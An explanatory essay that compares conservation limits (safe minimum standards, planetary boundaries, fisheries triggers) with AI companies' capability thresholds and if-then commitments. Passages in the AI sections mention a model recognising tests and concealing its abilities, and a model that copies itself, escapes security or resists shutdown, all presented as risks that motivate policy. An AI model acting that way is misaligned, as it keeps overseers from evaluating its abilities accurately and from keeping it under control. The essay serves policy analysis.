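# Safe minimum standards, planetary boundaries and capability thresholds in AI policy

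## Limits in conservation and thresholds in AI policy

Safe minimum standards, planetary boundaries and capability thresholds are rules for preventing irreversible harm when nobody knows exactly where it begins. The economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed safe minimum standards in 1952 for natural resources that people can deplete beyond recovery. In 2009, a group of Earth-system scientists proposed planetary boundaries, which are limits on human pressure on the climate, the oceans and other processes that keep conditions on the planet stable. Since 2023, the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have published capability thresholds, which describe dangerous abilities such as guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon. The developers have promised to add safeguards, or to stop, once a model has one of these abilities.

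*Planetary Boundaries* (Rockström, Steffen and colleagues, 2009) names safe minimum standards among the approaches it builds on. Thresholds in AI policy have a different origin. Anthropic (2023), the company behind the Claude models, modelled its scheme loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. But people in both fields face much the same problem. They have to choose a limit before the evidence is in, and then decide whether to keep to it when that becomes expensive.

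### Tipping points, limits and triggers

Writers in both fields use the word "threshold" for three different things, and a good deal of confusion follows.

A tipping point is the level of pressure at which a system shifts abruptly and becomes hard or impossible to restore. Rockström and colleagues call such points thresholds and describe them as "intrinsic features" of a system, which exist regardless of anyone's preferences. They give Arctic sea ice as an example. Ice reflects sunlight and open water absorbs it, so each loss of ice warms the sea and melts more ice.

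A limit is a level people choose to stay clear of harm. For carbon dioxide in the air, the same scientists judged that danger begins between 350 and 550 parts per million, and they set their boundary at 350, the cautious end. They acknowledged that science alone could not fix the number, since the right distance from danger depends on how much risk a society will accept. They knew of no planetary tipping point for some processes, including the spread of cropland, but still proposed that cropland cover no more than 15 percent of the ice-free land, because damage in many separate regions could add up to a global problem.

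A trigger is a reading that starts a response. Fisheries managers distinguish it strictly from the limit. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on North Atlantic fish stocks, lists the two separately in *Acronyms and terminology* (2012). Blim is the limit for the total weight of spawning fish, and Btrigger is the weight at which "a specific management action" begins. The trigger is set above the limit so that managers act before the stock falls that far. Pew Charitable Trusts (2015) describes how this works in the European Union. When scientists estimate that a stock is above its trigger, they put the chance that it will fail to produce enough young fish at less than 5 percent. Below the trigger, managers should cut fishing and add measures such as closed areas or different gear.

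The word "threshold" means different things in different fields. The Mediterranean fisheries commission, GFCM (2014), uses "threshold reference point" for a warning point between the target and the limit that triggers a response. Earth-system scientists use "threshold" to mean a tipping point. AI companies' capability thresholds are closer to the fisheries usage, because their main purpose is to trigger a response.

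News about planetary boundaries is easy to misread for the same reason. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries now breached* (2025) reported that ocean acidification had just become the seventh boundary humanity has exceeded. Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), a companion to the Potsdam Institute's annual review, still listed seven. In each case, pressure has passed a cautiously set limit and entered the range where danger may begin. This is serious, but it does not mean that seven systems have tipped.

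### Irreversibility, risk and uncertainty

A change is irreversible when no later decision can restore what people lost, or when restoring it would take longer or cost more than anyone could bear. Irreversibility matters here because people usually find the right level of something by going a little too far and then coming back, which they can't do after an irreversible change.

It matters more when the odds are unknown. Suppose a family wants to walk across a frozen pond. If the town has measured the ice for fifty winters and knows that at today's thickness it breaks under one party in ten thousand, the family faces a risk, which they can weigh against the longer walk around. If nobody has ever measured the ice, they face uncertainty. The ice may hold or break, and they have no odds to weigh. They also can't safely find out by trying, because they could drown if it breaks.

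Most cases in this field fall between the two ponds. Rockström and colleagues had physical theory and thousands of years of climate history, but still could not be sure where the tipping points lay, how feedbacks would shift them, or how long humanity could overshoot a boundary before crossing one. AI developers are nearer the unmeasured pond because they have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the odds of one.

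### The if-then commitment

AI companies put their capability thresholds inside promises called if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, set out the general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay releasing or building the model until they are. A usable commitment therefore needs a description of the capability, a test for it, a required safeguard, and a consequence if the safeguard is missing.

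Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no specialist experience. The safeguards are to offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and to store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. A developer that cannot do both should not release such a model or even keep it.

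Testing whether a model has reached a threshold is the difficult part. A decisive experiment would have novices try to make and release a real weapon, half of them with the model's help and half without, and nobody can run it. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, or have a human expert play the part of a future model to learn at which steps novices most need help. As of 2024, they most often just asked the model questions about biology and chemistry. These questions are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably not dangerous, but good answers are only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Karnofsky proposes leaving a buffer by acting when the tests suggest that the capability is near.

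The testing organisation METR, then called ARC Evals, had already described much the same structure in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It lists limits, protections, tests and a response. It also calls for accountability, so that outsiders can check that a developer keeps its promises and see when it changes them.

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It defined "AI safety levels" and committed the company to pause whenever its models' capabilities advanced faster than the protections for their level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. It graded four areas of risk from low to critical, though OpenAI called these grades speculative, and barred the release of any model that remained above medium after safeguards. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May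 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes it as based on "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm. All three companies have since revised these documents, and the practice has spread. Of the twelve company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

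### What corresponds to what

The parts of an environmental limit and of an if-then commitment line up roughly like this:

| | Conservation | AI policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What people measure | Control variable, such as carbon dioxide in the air | Result of a capability test |
| The line they choose | Planetary boundary | Capability threshold |
| The distance they leave | Safety margin below the suspected tipping point | Buffer between the warning test and the capability of concern |
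| What they do about it | Quota on the catch or the emissions | Safeguard, or a halt if there is none |

Conservation limits and AI thresholds are most alike in their safety margins. Anthropic designed its first tests to trigger slightly below the level of capability it was worried about. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods) and aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that training could safely continue while the tests ran. Fisheries managers also leave a margin, but theirs sits above the limit because fish stocks approach it by falling.

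### Where the comparison is weak

Environmental pressure is usually a continuous quantity that scientists can measure in the field, whereas testers have to infer a model's capability. The contrast is not absolute, because fisheries scientists also estimate their stocks, and Rockström and colleagues could offer no number for chemical pollution or for particles in the air. Still, a test result is weaker evidence about a model than an air sample is about the air. It records how the model responded to a particular way of asking, and better prompts, further training or new tools may bring out more. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that nobody could put a true upper bound on what a model can do. The company also foresaw that a more advanced model might recognise a test and conceal its abilities, a problem that does not arise when surveying fish.

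Part of this worry has come true. Anthropic (2026) reported a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end. Some lawmakers avoid the problem by using a compute threshold, a trigger based on the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to measure but is only a proxy for danger.

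A second mismatch seems to me larger than the problem of measurement.

A capability threshold seldom limits capability in the way that a fishing quota limits the catch. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its goal was "not to prohibit development of these models" but to make their use safe. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may release a model with "High" capability once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards during development as well. These rules restrict capability without safeguards. They resemble a requirement to filter factory smoke, which lets a factory grow as long as its smoke stays clean.

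A capability threshold becomes a ceiling only when no adequate safeguard exists. In 2023, METR staff thought that adequate protection against AI that could cause human extinction might require advances in basic science, and that a developer might commit to pausing indefinitely until then. How closely a threshold resembles a hard cap, a limit that applies regardless of cost, therefore depends on how hard the safeguards are to build and who judges whether they are adequate. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides.

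AI developers and attackers react to one another's rules, whereas ice sheets do not react to climate policy. Fisheries face a similar problem, since boats outside an agreement can take the fish its members leave in the sea. METR warned that the same could happen in AI, with cautious developers slowing down while incautious ones press ahead. It proposed an exit clause that would let a developer exceed the limit under stated conditions, but the developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to confirm first that circumstances have changed and to announce the adjustment.

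Attacks on AI models are harder to compare with anything in conservation. Users search for "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its own rules, and thieves may try to steal the weights. Poachers evade quotas too, but one poacher's success does not quickly spread the method to everyone else, as a published jailbreak can. A safeguard that was adequate at release may therefore fail a month later even though the model has not changed.

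Conservation limits and AI thresholds also differ in how much can be recovered after they are crossed. A depleted fish stock can often rebuild if fishing stops, and managers set their triggers with that in mind. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Theft of the weights has the same effect. Some conservation losses are also permanent, such as the extinction of a species, and a developer who offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw it. But a country that exceeds an emissions limit may still have time to turn back before reaching a tipping point, while a developer who has published a dangerous model's weights cannot reverse the release. That is a reason for stricter rules on publishing weights than on building a model. On the other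 side, Karnofsky argues in the Carnegie Endowment primer that open models bring especially large benefits, and that some risks may justify guarding a company's own models without justifying the loss of open ones.

### Three positions

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about how firmly a limit should bind. Some want a hard cap; Rockström and colleagues speak of "non-negotiable planetary preconditions". Supporters of the safe minimum standard would set a limit but relax it when the cost to society becomes intolerable. Others would set no fixed limit and would weigh the costs and benefits of a little more or a little less in each case.

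AI companies have drawn on all three approaches, sometimes within one document. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities reads like a hard cap, but the same policy allowed for "a substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose AI development threatened catastrophe. Dragan and colleagues described a weighing approach when they wrote that Google DeepMind's response to a warning should take into account "the overall balance of benefits and risks".

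Much of the disagreement is about whether harm jumps at a tipping point or rises smoothly. A fixed limit has little advantage over careful weighing if harm rises smoothly, but if it jumps, a series of small, sensible-looking steps can end in disaster. It also matters whether anyone can find the tipping point in time and, if not, where to set the limit. The remaining disputes are about whether fixed limits protected species, fish, air and the ozone layer better than case-by-case weighing did, whether a threshold restrains competitors or only the developer who adopts it, and whether AI companies kept to their thresholds once their models reached them.

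## The case for fixed limits

Supporters of hard caps know that limits cost money, but they think some losses should not be traded for other benefits at all, mainly because those losses can't be undone. A town that sells its park for too little can buy land for another. But no payment will restore the Greenland ice sheet if warming melts it, and most of the people who live with the higher seas will have had no say in the decision.

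Rockström and colleagues base their version of the argument on the Holocene, the roughly ten thousand years of stable conditions since the last ice age. Farming and cities developed in that period, and societies have since invested so much in fields, harbours and settlements suited to those conditions that they depend on them continuing. Modern societies have never existed under any others. On this view, people cannot sensibly trade a stable planet for other goods, because they need a stable planet to have those goods.

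### Small trades and hidden damage

Nutrients washing off farmland can turn a clear lake murky suddenly. A lake might be able to absorb the runoff from sixty farms without anyone knowing that number. Each year the local council considers one more farm. The farm would give a family a living, and the previous approval didn't make the water less clear, so the council agrees. The sixty-first farm turns the lake murky, although each decision looked reasonable on the evidence the council had.

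Defenders of caps argue that nobody could have calculated each farm's share of the risk to the lake, which the council would have needed to do to charge farms for that risk, as an economist might suggest. They add that people tend to treat a risk as zero when they cannot calculate it.

Damage to the planet can stay hidden in the same way. Land and oceans have absorbed more than half of the greenhouse gases people emitted over the past 150 years, but this uptake is now weakening, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2025*. In 2009 Rockström and colleagues warned that such buffering can "lull us into a false sense of security", and they pointed to the Antarctic ozone hole. Manufacturers believed that chlorofluorocarbons were harmless, and then most of the ozone in the lower stratosphere over Antarctica unexpectedly began to vanish each spring.

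Someone who weighs one decision at a time may also miss damage that appears elsewhere. In a deliberately extreme simulation that Rockström and colleagues describe, clearing the great tropical forests changed temperatures as far away as Tibet. Glaciers in that region are a main source of fresh water for about 500 million people. An official in Brazil deciding whether to clear forest for cattle would not normally consider the effect on that water supply.

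Fixed limits are also easier to police. An outsider can check a limit on carbon dioxide by comparing one measurement with one number, whereas checking a cost-benefit analysis requires redoing the whole estimate, including the value it puts on lives and on the future. A limit written in advance is harder to bend when somebody stands to gain from bending it.

Rockström and colleagues add that societies can still choose among many paths of development within the boundaries, which they compare to the edges of a playing field. They also allow that humanity might exceed a boundary for a while without crossing a tipping point, but they do not know for how long.

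### How scientists set a planetary boundary

The 2009 paper set out the method. Many of the same scientists revised it in *Planetary boundaries: Guiding human development on a changing planet* (Steffen, Richardson and colleagues, 2015) and again in *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (Richardson, Steffen and colleagues, 2023).

Setting a planetary boundary starts with choosing a process that helps regulate the state of the whole planet and that people are disturbing. The process must also fall within what the 2009 paper calls an "ethical time horizon", which is short enough for today's decisions to affect the danger and long enough to protect many generations. The search produced nine processes: climate change, ocean acidification, ozone loss, the nitrogen and phosphorus cycles, freshwater use, land use, the loss of biodiversity, particles in the air, and chemical pollution.

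Each process then needs a control variable, the quantity on which the limit is set. The scientists wanted measures that apply everywhere, track the process reliably and have good data behind them, but they could not always find them. For biodiversity they measured the damage itself, in extinctions per million species per year. For the oceans they used a proxy, the saturation of surface water with aragonite, a mineral that corals and many shellfish use to build their skeletons and shells. For phosphorus they measured the human pressure, the amount flowing into the sea.

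The third step is to estimate the zone of uncertainty, the range in which danger might begin. The South Asian monsoon is an example where scientists suspect a tipping point. Haze over the region blocks sunlight and can weaken the rains. Haze is usually measured as aerosol optical depth, which has a natural background of about 0.15 in the region. Steffen and colleagues judged that the monsoon would probably weaken substantially at around 0.50, and they set the zone at 0.25 to 0.50. The level at the time, about 0.30, was already within that zone.

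The scientists had much less evidence for setting a limit on extinctions. The fossil record suggests a natural rate of about one extinction per million species per year, but nobody knows what rate would destabilise the planet. They therefore set the boundary at ten, with a wide zone of uncertainty up to a hundred. The boundary is a round multiple of the natural rate, which is a reasonable convention but not a measurement of where danger starts.

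Finally, they place the boundary at the cautious end of the zone of uncertainty. They assume that no other boundary has been exceeded, which the 2009 paper calls a strong assumption. Its examples suggest that exceeding one boundary usually tightens the others. If so, the published limits are too generous now that the world has exceeded seven of them.

The Holocene is the baseline throughout. Richardson and colleagues report that the average global temperature varied by only about half a degree Celsius either way between the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Most boundaries nevertheless lie outside the Holocene range, because the scientists expect the planet to absorb some disturbance. In the 2009 paper, they claimed some confidence in three of the seven numbers and called the other four tentative, some of them "only our best guesses".

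### The carbon dioxide boundary

The figure of 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide comes mostly from evidence about when ice sheets formed. Over the past 65 million years, the planet was largely free of ice until carbon dioxide fell to about 450 parts per million, give or take 100. Rockström and colleagues used that range, 350 to 550, as their zone of uncertainty. They acknowledged that the inference is weakened because ice sheets may not melt at the same concentration at which they formed.

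Two other considerations supported the same conclusion. Climate models of the time predicted about 3 degrees of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, but they left out slow changes such as shrinking ice sheets. One estimate that included these changes was about 6 degrees. Arctic sea ice, mountain glaciers and coral reefs were already declining at the 2009 concentration of carbon dioxide.

The boundary has stayed in place through every edition, while the top of the zone has come down and the reading has gone up.

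| Edition | Boundary (ppm) | Upper end of the zone (ppm) | Reading (ppm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rockström and colleagues, 2009 | 350 | 550 | 387 |
| Steffen and colleagues, 2015 | 350 | 450 | 399 |
| Richardson and colleagues, 2023 | 350 | 450 | 417 |
| Planetary Health Check 2025 | 350 | 450 | 423 |
| Planetary Health Check 2026 | 350 | 450 | 426 |

The 2026 carbon dioxide reading, from Globaïa's *A Living Field Guide* (2026), is about three quarters of the way from the boundary to the high-risk line. At the average rate of increase since 2009, carbon dioxide would reach that line in about ten years. Steffen and colleagues lowered the line to 450 ppm because heatwaves, heavy rain and the loss of polar ice were already increasing at 399 ppm. Richardson and colleagues equate the range between the boundary and the high-risk line with roughly 1 to 2 degrees of warming, so the boundary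 is stricter than the Paris Agreement's 1.5-degree goal.

In 2009 governments were converging on a different limit, 2 degrees of warming. Rockström and colleagues observed that this limit mixed projections of damage with judgements about which damage was acceptable and which target was realistic. In line with the hard-cap position, they derived their own limit from the physical system and did not adjust it for what governments might agree to. As a result, their limit was out of reach from the start, since the air already held 37 parts per million more carbon dioxide than it allowed.

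Climate has a second control variable, radiative forcing, which is further past its boundary. Radiative forcing is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap near the Earth's surface. The boundary is 1 and the high-risk line is 1.5. The estimate was already 1.6 in 2009, though with a wide margin of error, and Globaïa gives 3.1 for 2026. Steffen and colleagues call forcing the more fundamental of the two measures, but their summary diagram uses carbon dioxide to show the state of the climate. Someone who sees only the carbon dioxide measure will think the climate is approaching the high-risk zone, although it has been there for years as measured by forcing.

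### Why a boundary is not a tipping point

Steffen and colleagues say that a boundary is "not equivalent to a global threshold or tipping point". Where they think a tipping point exists, they place the boundary well short of it, partly because they can't locate it exactly and partly to give people time to respond. Because the climate reacts slowly, a warning at the tipping point would come too late. Scientists disagree about whether they can detect such points in advance. Where Steffen and colleagues know of no global tipping point, as with land use, they set the boundary to protect the planet's general capacity to absorb shocks.

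In 2023 Richardson and colleagues renamed the zone of uncertainty the "zone of increasing risk". They thought the old name was misleading because risk rises within the zone, and uncertainty is only part of the reason for drawing it. They also wrote that no sharp line separates increasing risk from high risk. Scientists still use the terms inconsistently. The glossary of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's 2025 check defines planetary boundaries as "thresholds", a word that the 2009 paper reserved for tipping points.

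Supporters of fixed limits see the gap between the boundary and the tipping point as a safety margin working as intended. But the gap also makes a limit harder to defend politically. Nothing visible happened when carbon dioxide passed 350 parts per million, and a limit that people have exceeded for decades without an obvious disaster is easy to mistake for a false alarm.

### Seven of nine

Pressure was rising on all seven breached boundaries in the 2025 check, and it still is in the 2026 check, according to *Erde am Limit* (2026), a summary by the Leibniz-Gemeinschaft, the association of German research institutes that includes the Potsdam Institute. Sangomla's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026) lists four in the high-risk zone: climate, the living world, the nitrogen and phosphorus cycles, and "novel entities" such as plastics and synthetic chemicals.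 Land, fresh water and ocean acidity are in the zone of increasing risk. Only the ozone layer and particles in the air remain within their limits.

The number of planetary boundaries counted as crossed was three in 2009, four in 2015 and six in 2023. These counts are a poor record of environmental decline, because each of the four boundaries that joined the list after 2009 did so when scientists changed how they measured or set it.

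- Land was inside its limit in 2009, when the measure was cropland (12 percent of the land against a limit of 15). It was outside in 2015, when the measure became the share of original forest still standing (62 percent against a minimum of 75).
- Fresh water was inside in 2015, when scientists compared total consumption with a global maximum. It was outside in 2023, when they measured how much land had unusual river flow or soil moisture.
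- Chemical pollution had no number until scientists set the limit at zero untested substances, which the world had plainly exceeded.
- Ocean acidification crossed the line in 2025 with an aragonite reading of 2.84 against a boundary of 2.86. The boundary is 80 percent of the pre-industrial level, and researchers had just revised their estimate of that level upwards. With the old estimate the boundary would have been about 2.75, and the oceans would still have been inside it.

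The new measures may well be better, and most of the underlying pressures did grow, but some readings changed by more than nature could in a year. Forest cover rose from about 59 percent in the 2025 check to 64 percent in Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026), and the share of plant growth that people take fell from 30 percent to 21. Revised data are a likelier explanation than a sudden recovery. This weakens the claim that outsiders can easily check a fixed limit. They can check the carbon dioxide boundary, because its number and measure have stayed the same for seventeen years, but to check the headline count they need to know which edition of the method produced it.

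### What a breach obliges anyone to do

No law requires anyone to act when the planet passes a boundary, and no government has agreed to. A fisheries manager, by contrast, is supposed to cut the catch when a stock falls below its trigger. The scientists did not design the boundaries to create that kind of duty. Steffen and colleagues write that the framework "does not dictate how societies should develop" and leave those decisions to politics. They also warn against simply dividing the global limits among countries or towns.

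Some governments and companies use planetary boundaries voluntarily. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre, Amsterdam has compared its impact with them, and New Zealand has used them to assess its effects on the rest of the world. Some companies are experimenting with targets for water and land use in their supply chains. Tiina Häyhä, who co-wrote the 2025 check's chapter on such uses, called the efforts fragmented and said that stronger ways of holding governments and companies to their pledges were urgently needed.

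The planetary boundaries are therefore justified as hard caps, but most do not work as hard caps in practice. The exception is the ozone layer, where governments had signed a treaty with binding controls on specific chemicals more than twenty years before anyone proposed a planetary boundary.

### Who draws the line

A common criticism is that the boundaries present value judgements as science. The scientists partly conceded this in 2009, when they wrote that a boundary's position depends on how much risk "the global community is willing to take". They didn't ask that community, but chose the cautious end of the range themselves after consultations at a forum in Sweden in June 2008. All twenty-nine authors worked at institutions in Europe, the United States or Australia.

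They could answer that somebody has to propose a number, and that anyone who prefers more risk can use the top of the zone from the same table. This is a fair reply as long as the number remains a proposal. It is weaker when they also call preconditions "non-negotiable", because people can negotiate how cautious to be.

The boundaries also don't specify how countries should share the resource use they allow. The 2009 cropland limit left about 400 million more hectares for the whole world to plough. Rich countries had cleared much of their farmland long before, so a strict cap would have fallen hardest on countries that still had forest or savanna and growing populations to feed. Steffen and colleagues accepted in 2015 that the causes of the breaches and the resulting wealth are unevenly spread, and that their framework gave no guidance on what to do about it.

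This objection mattered at Rio+20, the 2012 UN conference on sustainable development in Rio de Janeiro. A UN panel had taken up the idea of planetary boundaries earlier that year, and the term appeared in early drafts of the conference's final declaration. Negotiators removed it, partly because some poorer countries feared it would push poverty and economic growth down the agenda. Frank Biermann and Rakhyun Kim, who study environmental governance, reviewed the debate in 2020 and found objections from Earth scientists, development researchers and scholars who study how science gains authority.

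### The "safe and just" reply

The Earth Commission, an international group of scientists that Rockström helped to lead, tried to answer the fairness objection by adding "just" limits to the "safe" ones. Safe limits protect the stability of the planet, while just limits protect people, other species and future generations from "significant harm". Where the two differ, the Commission adopts the stricter one.

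*Thresholds of significant harm at global level*, by Gupta, Abrams and colleagues, explains why the Commission thought safe limits insufficient. A planet can be stable while many people on it suffer serious harm. A safe limit also doesn't specify how people should divide what remains or how to regulate them.

Climate shows the difference. In Scientific American's *By Protecting the Planet, We're Protecting People, Too*, a co-leader of the Commission gives the safe limit as 1.5 degrees of warming and the safe and just limit as 1.0. At 1.2 degrees, tens of millions of people were already exposed to combinations of heat and humidity that can kill. For haze, the safe limit is an optical depth of 0.25 to 0.50, while the just limit is 0.17, which corresponds to the World Health Organization's standard for clean air. By 2023 the world had passed seven of the Commission's eight safe and just limits.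 (This is a different list from the nine planetary boundaries, and the two sevens are a coincidence.)

The co-leader also says that many poorer countries still have large areas of wild land and that it would be unfair to make them pay for protecting it, so richer countries may have to do more. Meeting the basic needs of the world's poorest people would put about as much pressure on the environment as the richest 4 percent do now.

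The reply deals with fairness better than with authority. Gupta and colleagues call the definition of significant harm "subjective, normative and difficult", and they suggest that the most the world should tolerate is possibly harm to 1 percent of the population, or about 80 million people. They admit that this leaves some people behind, but between 11 and 84 percent of people, depending on the domain, are already exposed to harm. A limit that includes justice therefore involves more value judgements than one that covers only safety, and the body that proposed it was set up by scientific networks, not governments. The Commission's article does at least set out the debates behind the numbers openly.

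A just limit of 1.0 degrees also serves a different purpose from a cap, which marks where to stop. Warming has already reached 1.2 degrees, so the limit can only show how far temperatures would have to fall.

### The halt commitments of 2023

The same reasoning appeared in AI policy in 2023, with one large difference: the companies wrote the limits for themselves.

Anthropic described the pause it promised in September 2023 as an incentive to solve the safety problems, since it could not continue otherwise. It also promised to write the tests for the fourth level of danger before training its first model at the third, so that it would not be setting the next limit after its models had already reached it. Anthropic has since dropped the commitment to pause.

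The framework that OpenAI (2023) published in December limited development as well as release, though less strictly. OpenAI graded each model before and after adding safeguards, which it called mitigations. It could not release a model that still rated "high" after safeguards, but it could keep developing one, since the framework allowed further development of "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'high' or below". If a model still rated "critical" after safeguards, OpenAI had to stop developing it, even if it never meant to release it.

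The definitions of "critical" describe abilities that would be very hard to contain. In cybersecurity, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in any software without human help. In biology, it could help anyone create a known threat, or help an expert create a highly dangerous new one. In persuasion, it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. In autonomy, it could survive and copy itself outside the company's control, escape despite current security, or do AI research by itself. OpenAI explains the autonomy definition with an argument from irreversibility, saying that controlling such a model "would be very difficult" and that it might be able to resist attempts to shut it down.

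The rule resembled a planetary boundary in three ways. A single critical score triggered it, so a low score in cybersecurity could not offset a critical one in biology. It also applied when OpenAI forecast that a model would reach the critical level, which left a margin for error. Finally, it did not refer to the model's potential value.

It was less strict elsewhere. Work that made the model safer could continue, and work on new capabilities could resume once the company could "reasonably assure" itself that this was safe. OpenAI told its internal safety group to recommend measures that disrupted the business as little as possible without compromising safety, and to treat a pause as a last resort. The company's leadership could decide without the group, although the board could reverse its decisions. Independent auditors were to check the scores, but on a schedule set by the safety group,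 the leadership or the board.

Critics of planetary boundaries would find more to object to in OpenAI's limit. Rockström and colleagues proposed limits on activities they had nothing particular to gain from, and anyone can look up the carbon dioxide reading. At OpenAI, the people who would lose money from a halt also defined the limit, ran the tests and decided what the results meant.

### The call for red lines

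In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and prominent AI researchers, signed a Global Call for AI Red Lines, which its organisers presented during the United Nations General Assembly. The signatories asked governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026 and provide ways to enforce them. The call did not set a final list of prohibitions, but the organisers' examples included giving AI systems control over nuclear weapons, using AI for mass surveillance, and building systems that can copy themselves without human permission.

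The signatories wanted governments to build on the companies' own commitments and hold every developer to the same limits. That would address the complaint that companies judge themselves. It would also require states with very different stakes in the technology to agree on where to set the limits, a difficulty that negotiators also faced at Rio.

Some red lines are easier to enforce than a capability threshold because they prohibit a use of AI. An inspector can in principle establish whether a government has connected an AI system to its nuclear command without measuring how capable the system is. Enforcing a ban on systems that can copy themselves, however, requires somebody to test what a model can do and decide how close to the line a developer may go.

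## The case for a limit that yields to intolerable cost

Supporters of the safe minimum standard also want a firm limit, but they would let society exceed it if the cost of keeping to it were intolerable. They expect this to be rare, because they think staying within the limit is usually cheap for people who start early.

### The critical zone

Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup grew up in Germany, where he spent summers on his grandfather's farm, and took a post at the University of California in 1938. *Siegfried Von Ciriacy-Wantrup and His Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation* (Vaughn, 1997) traces his thinking partly to the contrast between Europe, where land was so scarce that farmers looked after their soil, and America, where settlers had so much land that it was profitable to wear it out.

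Ciriacy-Wantrup's main work, *Resource Conservation*, appeared in 1952. A year earlier, he had explained its central idea to California's farmers in *Dollars and Sense in Conservation* (1951). A rancher can restore an overgrazed range by reseeding it or resting parts of it in turn, but nobody could restore the passenger pigeon once its breeding stock was gone. Resources like the pigeon have a "danger zone" below which people can restore them only at great cost or not at all. *Resource Conservation* calls this the critical zone, and a society meets the safe minimum standard by staying out of it.

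Ciriacy-Wantrup counted a loss as irreversible once reversing it became uneconomical, which can happen well before it becomes physically impossible. If engineers could rebuild a marsh for a billion dollars but nobody would ever pay that much, its loss counts as irreversible. Seidl and Tisdell (2000) point out in *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard* that the critical zone therefore depends partly on what technology people have, what they want and how their institutions work.

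He also doubted that a single number could usually mark the zone. He preferred to define the standard by practices that avoid the zone or by conditions that people must maintain. For rivers, he suggested keeping enough dissolved oxygen for fish to live, so that officials would not have to price every benefit of clean water.

Ciriacy-Wantrup claimed that the standard was cheap where people, not natural forces, were causing the decline, and only "if proper action is taken in time". Bishop (1972), in *Conceptual Economic Issues in Conserving the California Condor*, set out three senses in which Ciriacy-Wantrup thought the cost small: in absolute terms, relative to the losses it might prevent, and relative to what countries already spend on guarding against other dangers, through defence and public health. A species can survive as a modest population on a modest amount of land, so saving it seldom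 means giving up much.

### Choosing without odds

The possible losses are hard to estimate because people keep finding new uses for nature. Bishop (1977), in *The Economics of Endangered Species*, gives the example of the horseshoe crab. Some American states had paid bounties for killing it as a pest before medical researchers found that it could help detect bacterial toxins. By one estimate at the time, biologists had not discovered 8.5 million of the world's 10 million species and subspecies. Nobody could say which of them society could safely lose, or estimate the probabilities.

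Ciriacy-Wantrup borrowed a method from game theory that does without odds, and Bishop developed it. The decision-maker plays against nature and follows the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose that protecting a species costs $20 million, and that losing it would cost $300 million if it turned out to be the source of an important drug. The losses, in millions of dollars, are:

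| | Species proves valuable | Species proves worthless | Worst outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protect it | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Let it die out | 300 | 0 | 300 |

The worst loss from protecting the species is $20 million, and the worst loss from letting it die out is $300 million. Minimax therefore favours protection, however unlikely the drug is.

Bishop saw that the rule went too far. Someone who followed it would pay even $299,999,999 for protection against a possible loss of $300 million. A person who knew the odds and compared average losses would pay that much only if the larger loss were almost certain. If protection cost $20 million, the same person would pay if the chance of the loss were greater than one in fifteen. People accept some chance of disaster when they drive, as governments do when they set a defence budget.

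His second objection was that minimax requires somebody to know the $300 million figure. With an undiscovered drug, people don't know the size of the loss any better than its probability.

### The insurance premium

Ciriacy-Wantrup suggested in the 1960s treating the standard as insurance. Most homeowners buy fire insurance if the premium is small, without working out the odds of a fire, but they might well go without it if the premium came close to the value of the house. *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (Bishop, 1978) put the rule in the form that most later writers adopted, which is that society should avoid extinction "unless the social costs are unacceptably large".

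Ciriacy-Wantrup's 1952 book may have been stricter. Seidl and Tisdell quote a passage from a later edition that says the standard "should actually be realized under all conditions". But Bishop and Scott observe in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics* that Ciriacy-Wantrup also called it "an objective" of policy, which suggests that other objectives could sometimes come first.

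Bishop's two objections apply only when the cost is high. Paying a small premium is hardly extravagant, and the buyer needs to know only that the possible loss is much larger, not how large it is. The position therefore depends heavily on Ciriacy-Wantrup's claim that early action is cheap.

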